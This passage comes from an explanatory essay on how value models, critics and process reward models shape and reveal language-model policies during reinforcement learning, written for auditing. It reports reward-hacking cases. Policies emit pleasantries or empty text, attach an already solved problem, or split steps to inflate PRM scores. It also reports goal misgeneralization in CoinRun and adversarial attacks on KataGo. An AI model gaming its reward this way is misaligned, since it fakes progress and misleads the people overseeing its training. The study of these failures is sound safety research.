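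It is also hard to change one thing in a text and hold the rest fixed. Crafter represents the diamond and the pickaxe as separate entries in the agent's observation, so an auditor can change one without changing the other. But if an auditor deletes "suppose n is even" from a proof, later lines that depend on it become unjustified, and the change in value reflects both the missing assumption and those unjustified lines.

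McGrath and colleagues also had an agreed list of concepts, much of it already written as formulas inside a chess engine. Hilton and colleagues managed without a list because they could recognise a coin by sight. An auditor of reasoning might want to know whether an argument has used all its assumptions, or whether a program handles empty input. No standard set of formulas computes these properties for arbitrary text, so people would have to label many examples by hand or trust another model to do it.

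If the diversity hypothesis holds for language, there is some reason to expect readable features in language models, since they train on far more varied material than CoinRun levels. But in CoinRun the researchers found readable features mainly at the layer that detects objects. Higher layers seemed to respond to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The qualities that make a long argument promising, such as how well its parts fit together, seem more like those mixtures than like single objects.

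Fast querying is the advantage that carries over best. A value model can score an edited partial solution in a single pass, so an auditor can try thousands of edits and see which ones change the score. Much of that advantage disappears if the auditor also needs to know whether the scores are right. In Crafter, the rules supplied the expected answers directly, but an auditor who checks ten edits to a proof, using 100 continuations for each edit, would have to run the policy 1,000 times.

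## How accurate value models are, and what happens when a policy is trained against them

An auditor could skip most of those runs if value models were usually right. *Bringing Value Models Back*, which proposes a critic that reasons in text, also tests ordinary critics under fairly easy conditions. The researchers froze the policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base, so its true values stayed fixed while the critics learned them.

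### Bigger critics made similar errors

The researchers trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict whether the policy would solve mathematics problems, using ten random seeds for each size. They measured the critics' errors on 14,190 partial answers, which they made by cutting the policy's answers to 1,024 problems into segments. They had the policy finish each partial answer 16 times and used the share of successes as the true value.

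The average error was about the same at every size, although the largest critic had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. Results also varied sharply between seeds, so a developer who trained the same critic twice could get one that was noticeably worse than the other.

The paper also compares an ordinary critic with the text-writing kind on four sets of problems. These are the typical misses in percentage points, taking the square root of the mean squared error:

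| Problems | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons in text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (same source as the training problems) | 26 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 36 | 28 |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 23 | 16 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24 | 17 |

Part of each error comes from the measurement, because a success rate based on 16 tries has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. Even after subtracting the most noise this could add, the ordinary critic's typical error on familiar problems is about 23 points. When it outputs 0.5, the policy's real chance of success could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. If a policy nearly always fails, a critic can come close by always predicting a value near zero, so the smaller errors on AIME probably don't mean that critics evaluate hard problems better.

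A critic could be right on average and still be useless for finding mistakes. If it gave every partial answer the policy's overall success rate, its predictions would roughly match how often the policy succeeds, but its estimate would never drop at a bad step. So the researchers also tested whether critics could rank alternatives. They sampled several next segments for a problem and checked whether the one the critic rated highest also had the highest measured success rate. With two candidates, the ordinary critic chose correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With eight, it chose correctly 20% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The critic that reasons in text scored 71% with two candidates and 33% with eight. Some candidates probably had values too close for 32 continuations each to separate, so even a perfect critic would have scored below 100%.

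### Whether one forward pass is enough

According to the paper, these errors occur because an ordinary critic does too little computation. It reads the problem and the partial answer, then outputs a number after a single forward pass through the network's layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of operations it can perform in sequence. If a program must run for a thousand steps to show whether it works, and each step depends on the last, a network with forty layers has no obvious way to follow it.

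Complexity theory suggests a formal limit on how accurate a value model can be when it computes its estimate in a single pass. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The class TC⁰ contains calculations that circuits of fixed depth can perform, and theorists have shown that a single pass through a standard transformer falls within it. Others have constructed decision problems in which computing the value is as hard as any problem in P. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some problems in P are outside TC⁰. If they are right, no single-pass transformer value model of any size can compute all of those values exactly. Letting the model write text before it gives its estimate removes this limit in principle, because each new token allows another pass.

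This suggests why critics for mathematics might perform badly, but doesn't establish it. The constructed problems are worst cases, and the theorem is about value under the best possible policy, whereas a critic estimates value under the current one. Estimating a value to within ten points may also be far easier than computing it exactly. In addition, a limit on what the network can express should affect every seed, so the sharp differences between seeds suggest that unstable training was at least part of the problem.

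The evidence for the remedy is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The researchers had the critic write out its reasoning before giving a whole number from 0 to 10, which they converted to a value between 0 and 1. This lowered errors at every critic size and made them vary less between seeds, and errors fell as the critics grew. Each round of training took about 2.1 times the computation of PPO with an ordinary critic. The resulting policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in one run, compared with 50.9% across three runs with an ordinary critic and 50.0% across three runs of GRPO. A gain of one or two points may not be enough for many developers to bring critics back.

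Accurate value estimates depended more on knowing the policy than on general ability. GPT-5, a much stronger model that OpenAI released in 2025, estimated the values with a mean squared error of 0.164. Telling it the policy's size and average success rate reduced this to 0.129. An 8-billion-parameter critic had an error of 0.299 before training, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time, and 0.051 after training on the policy's actual results. GPT-5 could presumably check the mathematics better than the small critic, but it had little information about how this policy tends to go wrong or recover. An auditor without a value model therefore can't expect to replace one just by asking a stronger model to judge the policy's progress.

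### Are the written reasons the real ones?

A critic that explains its score seems to solve much of the readability problem. In the paper's one worked case, the policy dismisses a valid solution while trying to find where two curves have parallel tangents. The critic identifies the mistake in its text and lowers its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1. An auditor would learn much more from the explanation than from the number alone.

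The researchers did not test whether such reasons are faithful, meaning whether they actually produce the score. One could test this by editing the critic's text to call the dismissal correct and checking whether the score rises. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the score depends on something else, such as the length of the answer, even when the explanation is convincing.

The training gives some grounds for doubt. The critic earns

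1 − (r − v̂)²

where r is the outcome, 1 or 0, and v̂ is its estimate. If the policy's true chance is 0.3, the critic earns most on average by answering 0.3. But the formula contains nothing about the explanation, so a false diagnosis with a good number earns as much as a true one. The researchers initially had the critic imitate explanations by GPT-5, whose own estimates were poor. When they skipped that stage, the error ended at 0.056 instead of 0.051, so learning to explain in GPT-5's style contributed little to accuracy.

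### Rewards that rose while accuracy did not

In the frozen-policy experiment, nothing pushed the policy towards answers that the critic overrated. When a PRM is the reward, training does push the policy towards answers that the PRM overrates. This pressure is stronger than with a critic, because a critic only adjusts how training uses a reward from elsewhere. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) examined three PRMs for mathematics. Two were versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance of eventual success. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first incorrect step.

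The team began by editing solutions and watching how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution, padding it, trimming it or reordering sentences within a step should make no difference, and on average these edits moved the scores by 0.04 or less. Edits that broke the reasoning gave mixed results:

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
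|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

The last row is the most worrying, since a useful scorer should almost always reject a solution to a different question. According to the paper's main text, Skywork reliably catches such mismatches and Qwen mostly misses them. These averages, from the paper's own appendix, do not fit that description, so it is unclear which PRM does better here.

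Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, rewarding it with the PRM's score instead of checking its answers. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, and the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero.

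The two PRMs failed in different ways. Skywork's score is supposed to be a chance of success, so an average above 0.8 for answers that were almost all wrong is a false estimate. Qwen's score is supposed to reflect whether any step is incorrect, and the policy's one sentence contains no incorrect step. An auditor who knew what Qwen's score measured would not have mistaken a high score for progress, but using it as the training reward still rewarded the policy for avoiding mathematics.

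The team reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the policy had learned. Solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The paper attributes the other 57% to content, but accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so most of that share probably didn't come from better mathematics either. In the earlier editing test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. Training seems to have led the policy to write solutions whose scores depended far more on wording, though the different PRM sizes make the comparison inexact.

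The team got a contrasting result when it searched directly for extra text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, the smaller Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92, but the larger one's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's scores did not rise because they scored each solution by its worst step, so improving one step could not make up for another. Yet an ordinary training run defeated the Qwen PRM within 100 steps.

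These experiments are small, with eight solutions in the direct search and eight more in the check on its results. The policy could initially solve almost none of the AIME problems, so its accuracy had little chance to rise under any reward, and the paper reports no matching run with rewards for correct answers. The results show that a PRM's score can rise without any improvement in the work, but not how often this would happen with a capable policy.

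### Stronger models and other exploits

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used more capable policies and a PRM that had tested well beforehand. They trained the PRM on the human step judgements collected by Lightman and colleagues. When it chose among 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. It also beat the previous best score on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which human experts have marked the first error.

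The process reward model (PRM) failed almost at once when used as a reward. Cheng and colleagues traced the failure to how reinforcement learning usually assigns credit to a step, by adding up the rewards from that step onward. Suppose the PRM gives three planning steps a score of 1 each, then gives two faulty solution steps −1 and −0.5. The totals are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. Training would encourage the first two planning steps even though the solution fails, and the policy may learn to plan without solving anything. Their alternative, PURE, gives the worst score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps. The credits become −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0, so training no longer encourages the planning steps when the solution is bad.

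With the usual summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. With PURE, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% with verifiable rewards, and the PRM-based runs needed only about 30% as many steps to match the verifiable-reward run's accuracy on MATH-500. But at step 270 the PRM reward climbed while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write things like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores text without access to what comes after it, so it gave these harmless remarks high scores even though no solution followed.

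A PRM that explains its judgements can also be exploited. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained one with 14 billion parameters and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy learned to attach an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM then gave the attached problem a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A person reading the PRM's explanations might have caught this by noticing that they were about the wrong problem.

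Other exploits depended on how the researchers turned step judgements into a reward. In one version, the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the reward. A failed solution with four of its five steps marked correct earned 0.32 from this part. If the policy split those four steps into nineteen smaller ones, the share rose to 19 out of 20 and this part of the reward to 0.38, without any change in the mathematics.

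| What the policy did | Why the reward rose | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned without solving (Cheng and colleagues) | Planning scored well and the scores added up | Credited steps with the worst later score |
| Wrote one enormous step (Cheng and colleagues) | The baseline penalised answers with more steps | Calculated the baseline per token |
| Wrote a pleasantry or nothing (Cheng and colleagues) | There was no wrong step to mark down | Rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems |
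| Attached a solved problem (Rahman and colleagues) | The PRM judged the wrong problem | Allowed one answer and no text after it |
| Split easy operations into many steps (Rahman and colleagues) | The share of correct steps went up | Used only the PRM's final verdict, or penalised extra steps |
| Put everything into one step (Rahman and colleagues) | One correct step out of one earned full marks | Added a penalty |

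Some of these remedies worked well. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems, PURE trained stably and the policy's average rose to 53.3%. The run that used ordinary sums still collapsed at step 25, even with the same answers. Checking answers also did not prevent collapse in another run, where the policy started to produce long, repetitive text that still ended in the right answer. The checking program accepted this text, and training collapsed within five updates.

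Rahman and colleagues have the best evidence that a learned scorer can work as a reward on its own. With the format rules in place and only the final verdict counted, their policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with verifiable rewards. A control with random rewards showed no improvement, so training on an arbitrary signal does not explain the gain. This result counts against Cheng and colleagues' claim that hacking is "inevitable" when a PRM is the only source of reward. DeepSeek's researchers also used that word. Hacking may still be inevitable in longer runs or with stronger policies. The PRM had twice as many parameters as the policy, and the researchers had to discover several exploits before they knew which rules to impose.

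### Defences in mathematics and in Go

A more general defence is to train the scorer on attempts to fool it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) pairs a PRM with a generator that rewrites correct steps as incorrect ones. The generator earns a point when the PRM accepts a faulty step, and the PRM earns a point for each correct judgement. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler mistakes. In a problem about dice, it progressed from miscounting the odd faces to taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one.

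The paper reports that this PRM raised the accuracy of the models it guided by 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier PRM. An unweighted average of its listed benchmark scores gives a smaller gain, about 2.3 points. When the PRM supplied the GRPO reward for a 12-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward was for correct final answers. This suggests that reward hacking did not ruin the run, though plotting reward against accuracy throughout training would test this more directly. The PRM still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms did not alternate. The generator's training also used faulty versions of real steps, which may give little protection against a policy that writes a pleasantry or solves a different problem.

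Go is a harder test, because its best programs are far above human level and the rules always determine who won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, searches ahead using a network with move and value outputs, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Their best one won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large group of stones. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, so it was not a better Go player than KataGo.

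KataGo's estimates were good enough to beat top professionals, but a search guided by them repeatedly led it into the same trap. A search of that size should usually have found the trap if the estimates had been accurate in the critical positions. The move output may also be partly responsible, because it influences which positions the search examines.

KataGo was hard to defend. The researchers' first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, so they blocked this with a fixed rule. When they repeated the attack against the protected version, they found the trap with the large group, which won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the core weakness. Human experts could also learn the strategy and use it to beat several other Go programs. PRM developers face a similar problem but, unlike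 Go developers, can't generate unlimited practice games with a certain winner.

### Testing a scorer before relying on it

Supporters of explicit value models can reply that people found all these failures because they had a separate scorer to test. A developer can train a throwaway policy against the scorer, compare the score with real accuracy, and fix or discard the scorer before anything important depends on it. Tiwari and colleagues recommend such training runs before deployment and have released tools and data for testing PRMs. This is an advantage, and the exploits in the table show that it can lead to repairs.

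Simpler tests are a poor substitute for training a policy against a PRM. Rahman and colleagues trained one PRM to explain its judgements and another to give only the judgements. The PRM without explanations scored higher on ProcessBench, 67.5 to 65.7 on a 100-point scale, but the policy trained on its judgements did worse, averaging 44.1% against 47.4%. Cheng and colleagues' PRM passed the standard benchmarks, and the Qwen PRM withstood the direct search for text that would raise its score, but neither result predicted the problems that appeared in training.

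A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because even a full training run tests the scorer only under the pressure that the tester applies. If Cheng and colleagues had stopped at step 200, PURE would have appeared to prevent reward hacking, which began 70 steps later. A stronger policy might also find an exploit that the test policy missed, and a developer who retrains the scorer has to test it again.

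These tests also depended on knowing the right answers. The researchers could recognise reward hacking in mathematics because they could plot accuracy beside the score. Where no program can check the work, the score could rise in the same way whether the policy had improved or had learned to fool the scorer.

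## Whether the value model describes what the policy does

A scorer could pass all these tests and still reveal little about the policy. Its scores help someone auditing the policy only if they influence what the policy does, or at least match it. Whether they do varies between critics, PRMs used as rewards, and search evaluators.

### Why a bad critic can train a good policy

After each answer, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights slightly. For a prompt x and an answer y, ∇log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction by an amount that depends on the reward R. A critic's prediction enters as a *baseline*, b(x), which training subtracts from the reward:

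average update = E[(R − b(x)) ∇log π(y|x)]

On average, the baseline contributes nothing to this update. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the standard proof:

E[b(x) ∇log π(y|x)] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The sums run over every possible answer. The second equality holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. The third holds because the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so changing the weights can't change the total.

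Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a question, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and A is correct. The policy has a single weight, and raising it makes A more likely. If the probability of A is the standard logistic function of that weight, ∇log π is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B.

| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
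| 0 (no critic) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 (the true value) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 5 (an impossible value) | −1.60 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 2.25 |

An accurate critic halves the noise. A critic that outputs 5 makes the updates much noisier, and training lowers the probability of the correct answer, A, every time the policy gives it. But the larger update after B outweighs this, so the policy still moves towards A on average.

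The same proof works at each token, with the prompt and the text so far in place of x, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what the policy generates next. If the baseline were computed from the finished answer and predicted the reward perfectly, R − b would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

*Bringing Value Models Back* infers from this property that value models tolerate errors and resist reward hacking better than PRMs do. The same property makes auditing harder, because two critics with very different outputs can push a policy in the same average direction. A policy's success is therefore weak evidence that its critic was accurate, and a false estimate may not correspond to any mistake in the policy's behaviour.

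### How a critic's errors reach the policy

The proof applies when training compares the critic's prediction with the final reward. Developers often use *generalized advantage estimation* instead, which also draws on the critic's predictions for later points in the answer:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, which is zero until the last token. If λ is 1, the later values cancel and leave R − V(sₜ), so the critic only supplies a baseline. If λ is below 1, some later values remain. They depend on the token the policy just chose, so their errors no longer average out.

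For example, suppose the policy can continue a solution with step X, which leads to success 30% of the time, or step Y, which leads to success 60% of the time. The critic wrongly values X at 0.7 and Y at 0.5. If λ is 0, training favours X because the advantage depends only on the critic's next prediction. If λ is 1, training favours Y.

The critic's influence grows with the length of the answer. When λ is 0.99 and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the first token's advantage. About 95% of the weight is on the critic's predictions for the next 300 tokens.

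*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full marks. With a variant of PPO that limits how far each token's probability can move, training was stable when λ was 1 but unstable when it was 0.99. The critic was predicting values below 0 or above 1, and restricting its output to between 0 and 1 made training stable again. Standard PPO collapsed even with λ at 1, so critic error was not the only problem.

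Qi and colleagues also found that a common measure of a critic's quality, the share of variation in its training targets that it explains, can be misleading. The measure quickly approached 100%, so an auditor relying on it would have thought the critic almost perfect while the policy's training was still unstable. It rose so quickly because the targets were partly made up of the critic's own earlier predictions.

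Critics seem especially likely to harm training early on. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a language-model agent's policy collapsed immediately when training started with a randomly initialised critic. Later, the critic can fall behind the changing policy. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the further it falls behind, the more bias it can add to the updates.

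A critic may also have information that the policy lacks. Qi and colleagues gave some of their critics the reference answer, which the policy never saw. This made the critics' task easier, but a sudden drop in such a critic's estimate might mean that a step conflicts with the reference answer, so an auditor could not take the drop as evidence that the policy had detected anything wrong.

If a developer set all the critic's weights to zero after training, a policy that runs as a separate network would give exactly the same answers.

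### What a PRM's scores reveal about the policy

Errors in a reward can change the average update, unlike errors in a baseline. If a PRM's total score for an answer is R + e, where e is its error, the average update is the correct one plus E[e ∇log π(y|x)]. The proof that baseline errors cancel doesn't apply to this term because e depends on the answer. In the two-answer example, a PRM that scored the correct answer A at 0.5 and the wrong answer B at 0.9 would produce an average update of about −0.10, so the policy would learn to give B.

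*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, calibrated its output and used that output as the only reward for further training. The policy's accuracy rose above that of a policy trained on checked answers, and then fell back. The critic had provided useful baselines, but when its output became the reward, the policy also learned to produce answers that the critic overrated.

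An auditor can therefore learn more about a policy's training target from a PRM than from a critic. But the policy may have learned to do whatever happened to score well, like the policies that earned high scores for pleasantries. It may also have learned a habit that matched the PRM's standard only on the training problems.

Suppose a PRM rewards proofs that check special cases, and the only special case in the training problems is n = 0. A policy that always checks n = 0 will score as well as one that works out which cases need checking. On a new problem where n = 1 is the exception, the first policy will check the wrong case. The PRM might well give that proof a low score, but nobody could have predicted the mistake from the PRM alone.

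Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. The policy still acts competently in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. Unlike a policy that hacks its reward, it gets a low score.

### Choosing among the policy's drafts

In search, the value model can directly determine what the system does. Suppose a policy can continue a solution in four ways, with these probabilities and values:

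| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value model's estimate | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of selection from all four | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of selection from two random drafts | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

On its own, the policy most often writes A. If the value model compares all four continuations, the system always chooses B. An auditor would find the reason for that choice in the values, because the policy's probabilities favour A.

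However, the system can choose only from what the policy proposes. If it samples two drafts and keeps the one with the higher value, it chooses B about half the time, because B is often not among the drafts. There may also be a fifth continuation that would almost certainly succeed but that the policy almost never writes. Even if the value model rated it at 0.95, the system would hardly ever use it.

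Errors in the value model also affect what the system does. Suppose it wrongly gives D a value of 0.8. The policy writes D only 10% of the time, but a system that keeps the higher-valued of two drafts chooses it 19% of the time, and one that keeps the highest-valued of ten chooses it 65% of the time. More search increases the value model's effect on the output, whether its estimates are right or wrong.

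### Value-guided search in long reasoning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system of this kind for reasoning models. They cut off solutions from four DeepSeek models of different sizes at random points and had the smallest model finish them, which produced about 2.5 million examples. They used these to train a value model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict whether each attempt would end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer within the length limit. Its estimate for a partial solution is the predicted probability that the smallest model would reach a correct answer from that point.

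The search works in blocks of 4,096 tokens. For each partial solution, the policy writes two possible next blocks, and the system keeps the one with the higher value. When the solutions are complete, the system chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by their values.

The researchers tested the system on four high-school mathematics competitions. With the smallest DeepSeek model as the policy and a budget of 256 generations, they got these average scores:

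| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search with a weighted vote | 45.7% |

The best result used 64 generations according to the paper's abstract, but 256 according to its results table. Most of the improvement over a single answer came from sampling many answers. Weighting the votes with the value model added 3.5 points, and searching with it added another 2.5.

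To check that the value model's choices mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but kept blocks at random, still using the value model for the final vote. Choosing blocks by value gave higher accuracy at every budget, which is good evidence that the value model was steering the reasoning. It also made answers about 12% shorter on average, perhaps partly because the value model had learned to treat unfinished answers as failures.

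The policy still made most of the decisions. The average answer was 11,219 tokens long, so the value model chose between two blocks only about three times per answer, while the policy chose every token within each block. Smaller blocks gave the value model more control but reduced accuracy.

An auditor with the scores and the rejected blocks could reconstruct every choice the search made. A policy that writes its answer without a value-guided search leaves no comparable record. The search record doesn't explain the scores, though. In one of the paper's examples, the value model gave a block with a critical algebra mistake a score of 0.337, higher than some blocks with more obvious faults.

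A value model can guide a system without describing its policy. Wang and colleagues used the same value model to guide a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, although it predicted how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed. Average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 59.6% for majority voting. On AIME 2025, guidance reduced accuracy from 67.0% to 59.6%, or about two problems out of 30. The researchers suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed too much from the value model's training data.

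### When search hides a disagreement

AlphaZero's search relies more evenly on its value model and its policy output. It chooses which moves to explore by adding the average value of the positions found beyond each move to a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy output favours and shrinks as the search revisits them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero plays considerably worse when it samples moves directly from its policy output. This doesn't isolate the contribution of the values, because removing the search also removes the ability to look ahead.

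AlphaZero's policy and value outputs can contradict each other even when the program plays well. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. The program quickly learned to play perfectly, yet in many positions its policy output chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Training penalises errors in each output but does not directly penalise disagreement between them. The value errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited during training.

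Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement by converting values into move probabilities and comparing them with the policy's. This measure exaggerates the disagreement. If one of five legal moves wins and the others lose, even perfectly accurate values give the winning move a probability of only about 65%. A policy that always played that move would count as partly misaligned, even though both outputs rank it highest. Positions where one output finds a win and the other predicts a loss are much clearer evidence of disagreement.

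### The agent that ran past the wall

Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known example of a policy and critic that learned different things. They used CoinRun, the game in which Hilton and colleagues had traced value estimates to coins and buzzsaws. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which had always led to the coin before.

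To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared the values it assigned to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had come to associate reward with the place where the coin used to be. This comparison is more convincing than attribution alone, because attribution can divide credit oddly between features that always appear together, as the coin and the end wall had.

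Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so if the policy had pursued what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped there or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic had learned to value a poor substitute for the coin and the policy had learned a poor substitute for what the critic valued.

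The training process suggests how this could happen. Moving right usually brought the agent closer to the wall, which raised the critic's estimate. The policy could therefore learn to move right without learning anything about walls. No training level had space beyond the wall, so training never corrected this. The critic's estimates fed into the updates, since λ was 0.95, but that was not enough to give the policy the same goal.

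In this case, the critic could have helped an auditor see that the policy might have the wrong goal, but not which goal it had. The critic's value estimates did not depend on the coin, which correctly indicated that training had gone wrong. An auditor could have found this by editing images, before moving the coin in the game. But an auditor who treated the critic's highest value as the policy's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, which it never did.

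The critic may not have had a "goal" at all. Its high value at the wall was a forecast that the agent would soon collect the coin, as it always had in training. An agent that stayed at the wall to keep the forecast high would have earned nothing. On this reading, the experiment shows that a peak in a value estimate is not necessarily something the system wants.

CoinRun is also an extreme case. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, and placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Training also included nothing like the permeable wall, so the network's outputs there may be a poor guide to how often policies and critics disagree in more familiar situations.

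### Whether the same thing happens in language models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the wall experiment with a language model and its critic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a conjecture that goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. The conjecture concerns the policy's behaviour, and nobody tested it by examining a critic.

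The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which explored using a PPO critic's token-by-token values to measure confidence in individual claims. In preliminary experiments, the value rose when the text confirmed a conclusion, but did not fall when the text introduced an error that later led to a contradiction. According to the paper, this is because the critic predicts the final result. That can't be the whole explanation, because a serious error should also lower the chance of a correct result unless the policy usually recovers. The critic may have failed to detect the error until its consequences appeared in the text. The paper shows only two examples and doesn't compare the critic's values with the policy's choices.

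It is hard to guess whether language models would disagree with their critics more or less than the CoinRun agent did. In CoinRun, the policy and critic disagreed even though they shared their image-processing layers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies need features for choosing actions while critics need features for predicting reward, so shared layers can serve one at the expense of the other. Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separate networks specialise. The policy's network focuses on information relevant to actions, and the critic's on value and on how the environment changes. Language models often have separate critics, so the policy and critic could specialise in this way. But developers often start both from the same pretrained model, so they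 begin with much more in common than two randomly initialised networks.

Researchers could test this by using PPO to train a policy to repair programs whose last function is always the faulty one, then moving the fault elsewhere. If the critic gave higher values to edits in the last function while the policy edited the faulty one, or the reverse, an auditor would know not to infer the policy's aims from its critic. Removing the critic would not remove every mismatch between evaluation and action, because the hidden states of some language-model agents represent the better action even when the agent takes a worse one.

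## Reading value estimates from the policy's hidden states

A policy without a critic may still compute something like a value estimate when it chooses the next token. If auditors could recover that estimate from the policy, they would lose less when developers drop the critic. There is a theoretical reason to expect such an estimate, and several groups have looked for it in real models.

### Why a policy might contain values

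The theory starts from a version of reinforcement learning that pays the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Let Q(s, a) be the total the policy can expect after taking action a in state s, and let τ, the temperature, set the size of the bonus. The best possible policy is then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q/τ) over all the available actions. Defining V(s) as τ log Z(s) and taking logarithms gives

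log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

In this ideal case, an action's log-probability is its advantage divided by the temperature, τ. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the two possible next steps have Q values of 0.9 and 0.5. The policy takes the better step with probability 0.88, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.2 = 2. Anyone who knows τ can calculate the difference between the Q values from the probabilities.

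However, Q values of 0.5 and 0.1 would produce the same probabilities. The output therefore shows which step is better and by how much, but not whether the policy is likely to succeed. To find that out, an auditor has to look inside the network. Even V is not quite the chance of success here, because it includes the bonus for variety. In the example, V is 0.93, which is higher than either Q value.

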